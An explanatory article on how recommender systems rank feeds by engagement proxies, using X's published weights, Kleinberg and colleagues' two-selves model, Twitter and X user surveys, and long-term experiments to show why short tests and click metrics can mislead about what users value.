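# Long-term side effects of optimising recommender systems for a single metric

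## How a recommender turns a metric into a feed

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees on a website or app. The items may be posts, videos, products, songs or other people's accounts. Most large platforms run several at once. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists separate systems for the main feed, comment sections, notifications, autoplay and advertisements.

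The people who build recommender systems generally want users to be glad of what they see. User value is the usual term for how much a recommendation benefits users by their own considered judgement. Server logs can't record user value, but they do record engagement, meaning actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Designers therefore pick some of these actions and build the system to produce more of them. A click then serves as a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. The number that designers train, tune or select a system to increase is its objective.

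Ranking for a proxy metric can look successful in a two-week test and still leave users worse served months later. This is partly because of how recommender systems work, which is similar at most large platforms.

### From billions of items to a screenful

Moehring and colleagues divide the process of building a feed into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts the remaining pool, sometimes billions of items, to a plausible set, using methods fast enough to run on every item. Ranking gives each candidate a score. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other goals, such as avoiding five posts in a row on one topic. The metric enters mainly at the ranking stage. In a short survey of industrial practice, *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes ranking models as optimising engagement measures such as click-through rate or dwell time (how long a user lingers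 on an item).

X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually open example because it published the code behind its "For You" feed in August 2026 (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces one request through that code, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a model finds promising posts from other accounts. A ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. The system keeps fifty posts but shows only 35, using the extras to replace any that later visibility checks remove. X (2026) describes the ranking model as a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from its Grok-1 language model.

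Each prediction is the probability that this user will take a particular action on this item. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes Pinterest's system for suggesting related images, which predicts four actions: two kinds of click, a long click and a save. For every image a user saw, the training log records whether the user took each action. When the model assigns probability p to an action, the penalty is −log p if the user took the action and −log(1 − p) if the user did not. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. The trained model's probabilities match how often similar users acted on similar items, but the calculation does not include whether those users were pleased afterwards.

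### The score

A formula then combines the predictions into one number per item:

score = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each u is a weight. Pinterest adjusts its weights to suit business needs. Meta's formula for Instagram's Explore page, reproduced in *Instagram Explore*, also combines weighted probabilities. It adds those of actions such as clicking and liking, and subtracts those of negative actions such as asking to see less. Meta calls this a value model and describes it as "our approximation of the value that each media brings to a user". The software sorts the candidates by this score, and the sorted list, after any later adjustments, becomes the feed.

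X's August code gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20 and reporting a post −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not the count of likes a post already has, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so the predicted chance that a given viewer will report a post might be one in ten thousand. That would subtract 0.0234 from the post's score, roughly what a 5 per cent chance of a like adds.

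Such numbers quickly go out of date. Mick, a user who follows the code releases, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December.

Other adjustments also affect the final ranking. X multiplies the score of a second post from the same author by 0.625 and that of a third by 0.4375, and cuts the scores of posts from strangers by a quarter. *MetaStrategy* (2026), a paper on ranking in online shopping, varies the weights with each request, and notes that filters, diversity rules and position rules also shape the final list. Engineers have to set all of these too, mostly by experiment.

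### Why more terms may not help

A formula with sixty terms is still a single objective because it ranks items by one number, even though it looks more balanced than a formula that counts only clicks. The weights act as exchange rates between actions. Under X's August weights, one extra percentage point of reply probability makes up for ten lost points of like probability, whatever the reply is likely to say.

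How much the extra terms help depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose each engagement signal equals the item's true value v, plus a bias b shared by all the signals, plus its own random noise. If the noise is independent across signals, averaging K of them shrinks its typical size by a factor of the square root of K, so sixty signals cut it nearly eightfold. Averaging leaves b unchanged. If provocative posts attract more clicks, comments, shares and viewing time, adding those terms gives a steadier estimate of v + b rather than of v.

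In an invented example, three posts compete for the top slot in a feed. Post A is about a celebrity quarrel, B is a match report and C is a guide to a new tax form. The value column gives the chance that the user would judge the post worthwhile after seeing it.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of being judged worthwhile | Place by clicks | Place by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
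| B | 0.08 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |

Sorting by clicks reverses the order of value. Over a thousand views, putting A on top yields 120 clicks and 200 worthwhile views, while C would yield 50 clicks and 900 worthwhile views. (A stricter count would credit a post only when the user both clicks and finds it worthwhile. If the same chances hold among people who click, the figures are 0.024 for A, 0.048 for B and 0.045 for C. B now edges ahead of C, and the winner on clicks is still last.)

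The score can also include likes and watch time. Suppose posts A, B and C have like probabilities of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 and expected watch times of 30, 22 and 15 seconds. With a weight of 1 on clicks, 2 on likes and 0.01 on each second watched, their scores are 0.54, 0.38 and 0.24, so A still ranks first. Any positive weights would give the same order, because A is higher than B, and B higher than C, on all three measures.

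Adding a term with a different bias does change the order. Suppose the score is the click probability plus w times the probability that the user judges the post worthwhile. When w is below 0.1, the posts stay in click order. At exactly 0.1 all three tie at 0.14, and above that C comes first. Getting a usable estimate of the second probability, for instance by surveying users, is the hard part in practice. Some platforms use the content of the post. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* includes a language model's prediction of how informative a post is, based on its content.

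Real engagement signals do not all favour the same content either, so the choice of weights matters. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes an observational study of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of their interactions, yet replies were where people engaged with posts at odds with their own stated values. An observational study cannot establish how much weight X's ranker gave those replies. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said publicly that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that giving it more weight on friends' posts had cut such content by an order of magnitude. That reduction is the company's own figure. Bier called the change a 15x boost, but the published code adds 15 to a base weight of 5 for original posts between people who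 follow each other, which quadruples the weight.

### Launch tests as a second layer of optimisation

The ranking formula is only part of the process. Teams of engineers also keep proposing changes, such as a new weight, a different filter, a larger button or an extra notification. They choose among these with A/B tests, which give the changed system to randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. If the chosen metric goes up, the team usually ships the change.

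This is optimisation too, although no single model carries it out. A change that raises clicks by 0.3 per cent is too small for any user to notice, but twenty of them in a row raise clicks by about 6 per cent. The process also affects parts of the product that the ranking model does not control, such as how often the app sends notifications. Even if a team removes clicks from the score, launching only changes that raise clicks will still make the system as a whole drift towards whatever gets clicked. In the three-post example, a test that replaced C with A in the top slot would show a 140 per cent rise in clicks, but the dashboard would not record the 700 worthwhile views lost per thousand.

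"Maximising engagement" can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, separates four levels at which a company can pursue a metric. In this scheme, a holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old system for months so that slow effects have time to appear.

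| Level | What it decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue |
| Holdout objective | Team goals over 6 to 12 months, measured against the holdout | Change in daily active users, items viewed, quality |
| Launch objective | Whether to release a change, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, items viewed, quality |
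| Ranking formula | The order of items in each feed | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

A company's long-term goal can conflict with the data it uses to approve changes. It may sincerely want people to still be using its product in a year, but approve each change based on two weeks of click data. Moehring and colleagues argue that companies encourage this by rewarding product teams for short-term gains in usage. They want platforms to continuously run holdout experiments that last a year or more.

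### Retention, and how far ahead the system looks

Platforms usually address the weakness of clicks by judging changes on retention, which is whether users come back after a set time, such as the next day or the next month. In a January 2026 account of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, Meta reports testing changes on more than ten million users and measuring success partly by a top-level retention metric. It also acknowledges that models trained only on engagement signals tend to favour videos with high short-term value, at the expense of the interests that matter for the product's long-term usefulness.

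Ranking by predicted engagement seems to bring people back. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users on a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, spent much less time on the service and returned less often, and that the gap lasted for months or years. When Facebook and Instagram tried largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. This is good evidence that the full ranking systems hold users' attention better than recency does, but weaker evidence for engagement prediction in particular, because those systems also included quality scores and many other terms. Retention is also only a proxy for value, since people return to some services out of habit.

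Tuning a ranking formula directly for retention is hard. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for estimating which weights would maximise retention. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations. Analysts have plenty of past data, but they cannot fully separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of differences between users.

There is a further distinction, between short-horizon and long-horizon optimisation. A short-horizon system picks the item with the best immediate response. A long-horizon system picks the item with the highest expected total over many future steps,

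r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the response now, r₁ the response at the next step, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later responses count. Setting γ to zero gives back the short-horizon system. Suppose that showing post A leaves the user a little warier, so that the chance of a click falls by 0.01 on each of the next ten visits, while post C has no such effect. With γ close to 1, A is worth about 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 clicks and C is worth 0.05, so the long-horizon system shows C.

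That solves the problem in this case, but the same sum would also credit an item for making the user easier to please later, whether or not the user would welcome the change. The two layers can also have different time horizons. A formula may sort by immediate clicks, but if a company keeps the weights that bring the most people back after six months, it is selecting for long-run effects even though no model optimises for them.

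Apart from the wary user, the arithmetic above assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, so that A always draws 12 clicks per hundred views. After launch, four things can change them. Users' reactions can change, as people who keep clicking on disappointing posts learn to ignore them or leave. The training data change, because the next version of the model learns from responses to items that the current version chose. What users see may also change their preferences. Finally, creators change what they make. Within days of X's August release, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed on advice about how to work within the system.

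## Why clicks and likes differ from what users value

Clicks can mislead even if nothing changes after launch. A ranking model may predict perfectly what someone will click, yet that person may later wish they had seen something else. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences being a good enough guide to what users value.

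### Two selves in one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be unable to stop and may be hoping that someone will move the bowl away. The paper applies this idea to a mathematical model of a person scrolling through a feed. It assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading their behaviour.

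The user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The reflective self receives the value of what the user sees but can end the session only when the impulsive self has lost interest. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it has an accurate idea of what an average visit is worth. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's interests as the person's real ones.

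After each item, the user's reflective self still wants more with probability q. Each item is worth v̄ on average until the reflective self has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W if the user had spent it on something else.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as the reflective self wants more, which is 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net gain of v̄ − W. The second lasts as long as the impulsive self keeps going, which is p/(1 − p) items on average, each with a net loss of W. Adding the phases gives

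value per session = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Raising p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, makes sessions longer and less valuable. Raising q makes them longer and more valuable if v̄ is greater than W. The platform can see the number of items but not the value.

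The table applies these formulas to invented numbers, with v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Value per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds reflective interest for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more again | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test comparing either the second or the third row with the starting point would show the same 80 per cent rise in use, even though one change nearly doubles the value of a session and the other cuts it by 40 per cent. In the last row, a visit leaves the user worse off overall, so the user quits. A platform moving down the last three rows would see healthy growth and then suddenly lose its heaviest users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest at the point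 where their value to the user has fallen to zero.

Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, so some of it can be good for users. If v̄ = 3 + p, for example, the value of a session peaks at 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and the user sees roughly six items. Sessions keep getting longer as p rises further, and when p reaches about 0.94 the user sees nearly twenty items and gains nothing.

Content that increases use can also be worse for users when p is zero. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone's reflective interest for longer than one good short video because it takes longer to reach the point. Doubling the length of the first phase to ten items while halving v̄ to 1.5 cuts the value of a session from 10 to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the content that maximises use is worse for users than the best available, it must either be more moreish or hold reflective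 interest for longer while being worth less per item. Where no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value per item, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value.

So a designer needs to know what kind of content a platform has, which session length alone cannot show. If people differ in how good their alternatives are, moreish content drives some of them away while lengthening the sessions of those who stay, so longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign. Another is many users leaving as soon as the app suggests a break. Kleinberg and colleagues also propose surveying a small sample of users after their sessions. In these surveys, when p is above q, users should rate very long sessions lower than moderately long ones, because most of the extra length comes from the second phase.

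The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not measure p or q on any real platform. It leaves out habit formation and assumes that users predict their own sessions well. Someone who always expects to scroll for five minutes but always scrolls for forty could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off. In that case, even the number of visitors would be a misleading measure of what users value.

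Users could perhaps correct the system by ignoring the posts that tempt them. Shirali (2025) models this in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, where the reflective self chooses whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self determines for how long. Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but listens to it for four minutes at a time and to a favourite singer for ten. A system that maximises listening time will recommend the singer unless the user refuses the singer more than 60 per cent of the time. Users who refuse give up a little enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only for those who plan far enough ahead. Shirali also finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to plan.

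### What selection does to an imperfect measure

Users with no inner conflict would still face a problem, because a recommender system picks the highest scores from a very large pool. Suppose the value of posts has variance 1, and each post's proxy score x is its value plus independent noise of variance s. Both follow a normal curve centred on zero. The expected value of a post with score x is then

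x/(1 + s)

Value accounts for 1/(1 + s) of the variation in scores, so on average it accounts for the same fraction of any particular score. A post is worth, on average, half of what its score suggests when s is 1, and a tenth when s is 9. Because the average shortfall is a fixed fraction of the score, it grows as the system searches a larger pool for higher-scoring posts.

| Posts in the pool | Top score, s = 1 | Its expected value | Top score, s = 9 | Its expected value |
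|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

This is a simple, mild case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The value in the table still rises as the pool grows, though more slowly than the score, so a platform with this kind of error would overestimate how much it was helping people but would still be right to search a larger pool. Adding more engagement signals would reduce s, but never below the variance of any bias they share.

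The outcome is worse when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal curve. Suppose that s is 1 and that ten posts in a pool of 10,000 get an extra 10 points for a reason unrelated to their value, such as a startling thumbnail. Those ten will almost certainly fill the top ten places. Their average value is zero, the same as a random post's, whereas the top ten would have averaged about 2.4 without the extra points. In this pool, a post that scores 4 is more valuable on average than one that scores 10. The reverse holds if value is heavy-tailed and the errors are small, because an extreme score then usually belongs to an exceptionally valuable post.

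Bait raises clicks and lowers value at the same time, unlike the errors in the two cases so far, which are unrelated to value. Suppose a post's score is its quality plus its bait, its value is its quality minus c times its bait, and quality and bait vary independently, each with variance 1. The expected value of a post with score x is then x(1 − c)/2. If c is 0.5, a post is worth a quarter of its score on average. If c is 1, the score carries no information about value. If c is 2, the posts with the highest scores are on average the worst in the pool, so searching harder for high scores does more damage. If bait varies more than quality does, selection starts to reduce value at a smaller c. With four times the variance, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.25.

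The three posts in the earlier example fit this last pattern, because sorting them by clicks reversed their order of value. Finding out which pattern a real feed follows requires data, and the pattern probably varies with the kind of content.

### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

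The chronological tweets are a useful baseline because they reflect the user's own choice of accounts. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
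| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across the whole feed, but they liked its political choices less than the most recent political tweets from accounts they followed. The difference is modest. If the ratings followed a normal curve, users would rate a chronological political tweet higher than a ranked one about 55 times in 100. Sorting by time still did better on political tweets, even though the algorithm had every post and a record of the user's past behaviour to work with.

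With the ranked tweets, readers reported more of all four emotions the survey covered: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected people to be happier and less angry, because they reasoned that platforms keep the algorithms that bring users back. Twitter had already found in internal experiments that the ranked feed kept people on the service longer. For political tweets, then, ranking that increases time spent conflicts with what users say they want.

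The researchers also sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said they wanted and kept the top ten. These tweets contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less partisan content than those Twitter ranked highest. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up about the same share as before. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore give people a calmer feed that also agrees with them more.

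The small pool may partly explain that tendency. The algorithm had picked about half of the twenty tweets for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose. When the researchers broke ties in favour of non-hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

The study has other limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions about every tweet, which people don't do when they scroll normally. The baseline also partly depends on the algorithm, since people often follow accounts it has shown them. But the main pattern has also appeared on the social network Bluesky. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes a test there around the 2024 US election, in which an engagement-based algorithm amplified moral,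 emotional and in-group content.

### Which values X amplifies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked X users about their values in general, rather than their reactions to single tweets. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study mentioned earlier in connection with replies, 715 Americans rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. For posts from accounts that participants followed, the researchers measured which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

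They compared these patterns using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The values in posts from followed accounts matched users' own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with users' own values, at −0.15. The algorithm gave more prominence to posts expressing tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and less to posts expressing caring and dependability. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second sample, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

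Epstein and colleagues looked for the cause by examining what users did during the following day. The table shows how well the values in posts matched the values of the users who acted on those posts.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they reply to things whether or not they fit. X's published code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm treats arguing as a sign of interest and shows users more posts to argue with. This explanation fits what X's former head of product has said about replies and ragebait. However, the labelled data contain only 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those actions were replies, as in the study overall,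 the finding about replies is based on about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

The study found that users are less likely to like or repost content they disagree with. Stanford HAI's popular account of it, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the findings by reporting that users are more likely to engage with such content. The problem the study identifies is narrower, and a designer could address much of it by giving replies less weight.

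### Content that people put up with

Political anger is the best-studied example of the gap between engagement and value, but much of what people regret watching is dull. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the term "tolerance" for what happens when someone opens a video that looks promising, watches for a while, realises it is not what they wanted and feels they have wasted their time. The log records a click, and the next version of the model learns to recommend more such videos.

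The researchers first ran two surveys through a Chinese website for software developers, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the second, 59 per cent said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time after exploring something that turned out not to interest them, and 70 per cent said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. The respondents were volunteers from a technical audience, and the questions described the bad experience before asking about its effects, so these figures probably overstate how many people would leave.

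The researchers then looked for signs of tolerance in activity logs. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted clicks after which users didn't buy the item, add it to their basket or save it as a favourite. On the short-video app Kuaishou, they looked at how much of each video people watched. On both, users with more signs of tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active in the next.

Regression to the mean could explain the Taobao result. The study measured activity by the number of items clicked, and tolerance by the number clicked without any follow-up. Someone who clicks more than usual one week will score high on both, and will probably click less the next week whatever they thought of the recommendations.

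The third part of the study is stronger because it was a randomised experiment, on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of active users. The service had been training its ranking model to treat every click as a success. Zou and colleagues tested two other versions of the model. The first treated a click as a failure if the user then watched a smaller share of the video than they usually did. The second still treated such a click as a success, but gave it less weight the further the viewing fell below the user's norm. Each experimental group had 80,000 users, and the tests lasted seven days.

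The share of users who came back the next day rose by 0.67 per cent in one test and 0.36 per cent in the other, while watch time fell. The two-selves model predicts this result if the lost minutes came mostly from the second phase of the session, after the reflective self wants to stop. A team that judged the same change by watch time would have rejected it. But a week is a short period, and nobody asked these users whether they were more satisfied. Next-day returns are a better sign of value than watch time, but they are still a form of engagement.

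### The defence of revealed preferences

Platforms have reasons to trust behaviour over surveys. Watching a video takes time, whereas ticking a box to ask for more science documentaries takes almost none, and the answer may describe the person the user would like to be. Platforms can also collect huge amounts of behavioural data from every user, while surveys reach few people and tire them. People also seem to choose engagement-ranked feeds. In an experiment on X reported by Nature Asia (2026), users assigned to the algorithmic feed engaged more with the platform. In another X experiment, described in The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, participants whose feeds had hostile political posts removed spent slightly less time on the site and gave fewer likes.

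There is also evidence that people's attraction to low-quality content does not come from algorithms. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed more than ten million posts from January 2024 that linked to news sites, across seven platforms. It compared posts by the same user, which removes differences in follower numbers. Links to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7 per cent more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality ones. The pattern held on every platform, including Mastodon, which does not rank posts by engagement.

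This is good evidence that people's own reactions cause part of the gap, but it does not show that they are glad of the result. The two-selves model predicts the same behaviour on a platform that does no ranking, just as the guest at the party eats the chips without help from an algorithm. The effect is also small, and high-quality news attracted far more engagement in total because people shared much more of it.

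The survey answers in *Milli and colleagues'* study look more like real, somewhat unflattering preferences than mere self-presentation. Self-presentation may explain some of the answers, since participants may have felt that they ought to dislike angry political tweets. But if they had only been trying to look good, they should also have rejected attacks on the other political side, and those appeared at about the same rate as before in the feeds built from their answers.

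Surveys have other weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. People may answer a different question from the one the designer intended. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed should contain, but some of their answers reflected views about what other people ought to see. They also judged the balance of the whole feed, which questions about individual posts cannot capture.

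People also leave out much of what they want when they describe their preferences. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested an interview in which a language model suggested refinements and awkward cases to users before their feed was built. The resulting feed was preferred by 48 per cent of participants, while 29 per cent preferred the one built without the interview and the rest were neutral. The gain was largest for people whose first description had missed their more particular tastes. Better questions can therefore remove some of the error in stated preferences.

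Even when users state their values carefully, re-ranking their feed to match may make less difference to them than the change in order suggests. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set how much weight their feed should give to various values. The new order was almost uncorrelated with the engagement-based one (average rank correlation 0.06). Participants could recognise the re-ranked feed 73 per cent of the time when they had set a single value, but only 62 per cent when they had set several.

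A better test of stated preferences is whether people act on them. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a video feed to what users say they want to see more of or avoid. Its users spent a larger share of their watch time on content they had asked for than users of a baseline system did. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that people ask for worthy videos and then skip them, because their feeds also contained more of that content. The share would have risen even if they had watched every video for the same length of time.

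The disagreement is smaller when different kinds of engagement are considered separately. Reposts and likes on X fit what people say they value, but replies mostly do not. In the two-selves model, opening the app is a considered decision, but scrolling to the next item often is not. A defender of revealed preferences can reasonably rely on the more deliberate actions and disregard the reflexive ones. Deliberate choices can still narrow what people see, however. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything matches the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", but guessed that many people do want to see diverse content.

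It also matters where engagement and survey answers disagree. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to identify the content for which engagement is a poor measure of what users value, since there will never be enough answers to rank everything. Meta already surveys users about their interests. On Twitter in 2023, engagement ranking would have looked like a small success when averaged over the whole feed, and its failure on political tweets would have been visible only by examining them separately.

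## Slow reactions that short experiments miss

People learn from what an app has already shown them. Someone who has opened three disappointing notifications is less likely to open the fourth. After a few more, they may ignore all notifications, turn them off or delete the app. *Push Notifications*, a guide for people who build notification systems, points out that the platform then permanently loses a way to reach that user, even when it has something useful to send.

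Use can also grow with experience. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe two patterns they looked for in experiments at Microsoft. Novelty is the appeal of something new, which makes early results look too good because it fades. Primacy is the growth in use as people adopt a feature, so early results look too poor.

Launch tests of a week or two usually end before either process has finished. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants noted that a ranking change on social media can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users.

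### A gain that becomes a loss

Suppose a team adds a daily "you may have missed this" notification. After t days, its effect on visits, in per cent, is

effect = 3 − 4(1 − e^(−t/60))

The 3 is the immediate gain from reminding people that the app exists. The rest is the loss as users learn that the notifications are rarely worth opening, which starts at zero and grows towards 4. The effect is about +2.2 per cent on day 14, zero near day 83 and about −1 per cent after a year. Over a two-week test, the gain would average 2.6 per cent.

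The team might notice the effect shrinking during the test but could not tell where the decline would end. The table compares this curve with a harmless one, 2 + e^(−t/8), in which early curiosity wears off and a steady gain of 2 per cent remains.

| Day | Users learn to ignore it | Only the novelty fades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| 7 | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| 14 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| 30 | +1.4 | +2.0 |
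| 83 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| 180 | −0.8 | +2.0 |
| 365 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

During the first two weeks, the curves never differ by more than 0.15 percentage points, too little for most tests to detect.

The problem takes even longer to appear in the total number of visits. By day 83 the notification has gained the app almost a day's worth of visits. That gain is gone by about day 235, and from then on the app loses more than three and a half days' worth of visits a year. A company that counted only the first seven months would still see a net gain, so by that measure it would be right to keep the notification.

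### Fewer notifications, more use

Facebook ran an experiment in which it filtered notifications so that users received only the relevant ones. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A team that judged the filter after two weeks would probably have dropped it. Sigerson and colleagues, citing a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team, list the experiment among the public cases in which the long-run effect had the opposite sign to the short-run one.

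Without a reported effect size or number of users, the experiment is better evidence that such reversals happen than of how large they are. The direction of the result does not identify the cause either, since users may have begun to trust the notifications again, or fewer may have turned them off.

Notifications chosen by predicted clicks tend to go to people who would have opened the app anyway. Suppose Ana has a 90 per cent chance of visiting today without a notification and 92 per cent with one, while Ben's chance rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Ana may be more likely to click, but notifying Ben adds five times as many visits. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement, when it chose them by the difference they would make instead of by predicted clicks.

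Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a further change, which made notifications more varied, again reduced their number and raised engagement rates. The higher rates are weak evidence on their own, because dropping the least-clicked notifications raises the average click rate even if nobody behaves differently.

Some prompts remain beneficial in the long run. Sigerson and colleagues also describe a test at Pinterest of badges, the small markers that tell users something new is waiting. Badges raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent soon after launch, but in an experiment that lasted more than a year, the gain shrank to 2.5 per cent. The early figure was nearly three times the later one, yet launching badges was still the right decision on that metric.

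### How Google measured learned behaviour

Google's researchers use the term "ads blindness" for users becoming less inclined to click on ads, and "ads sightedness" for the reverse. Both are hard to measure because a long A/B test measures them together with the immediate effect of a change. If Google shows more ads, for example, the click rate may fall at once because the extra ads are less relevant, and then fall further as people learn to skip them. The immediate effect also drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system, often by more than the learned effect the researchers want to find. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found it "basically impossible" to correct for this drift with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment instead.

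In their simplest design, one group has the usual system for several months while the other has a changed one, and then both get the usual system. Since the two groups now use the same system, any remaining difference in behaviour comes from what they saw before. A similar period before the test shows whether the groups started out alike. But the researchers learn nothing about the slow effect until the treatment is over.

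To follow learning as it happens, they added another group that also gets B, but drew its members afresh each day from a large pool of people who almost always get A. Each day, this group and the long-term test group see the same system, but only the long-term group has had time to get used to it. The table shows the calculation with invented click rates.

| Group | Sees today | Is used to | Clicks per 100 ads |
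|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A | 2.0 |
| Drawn afresh each day | B | A | 1.8 |
| Long-term test | B | B | 1.5 |

The immediate effect of B is −0.2 clicks and the learned effect is −0.3. A plain A/B test would show only the total of −0.5.

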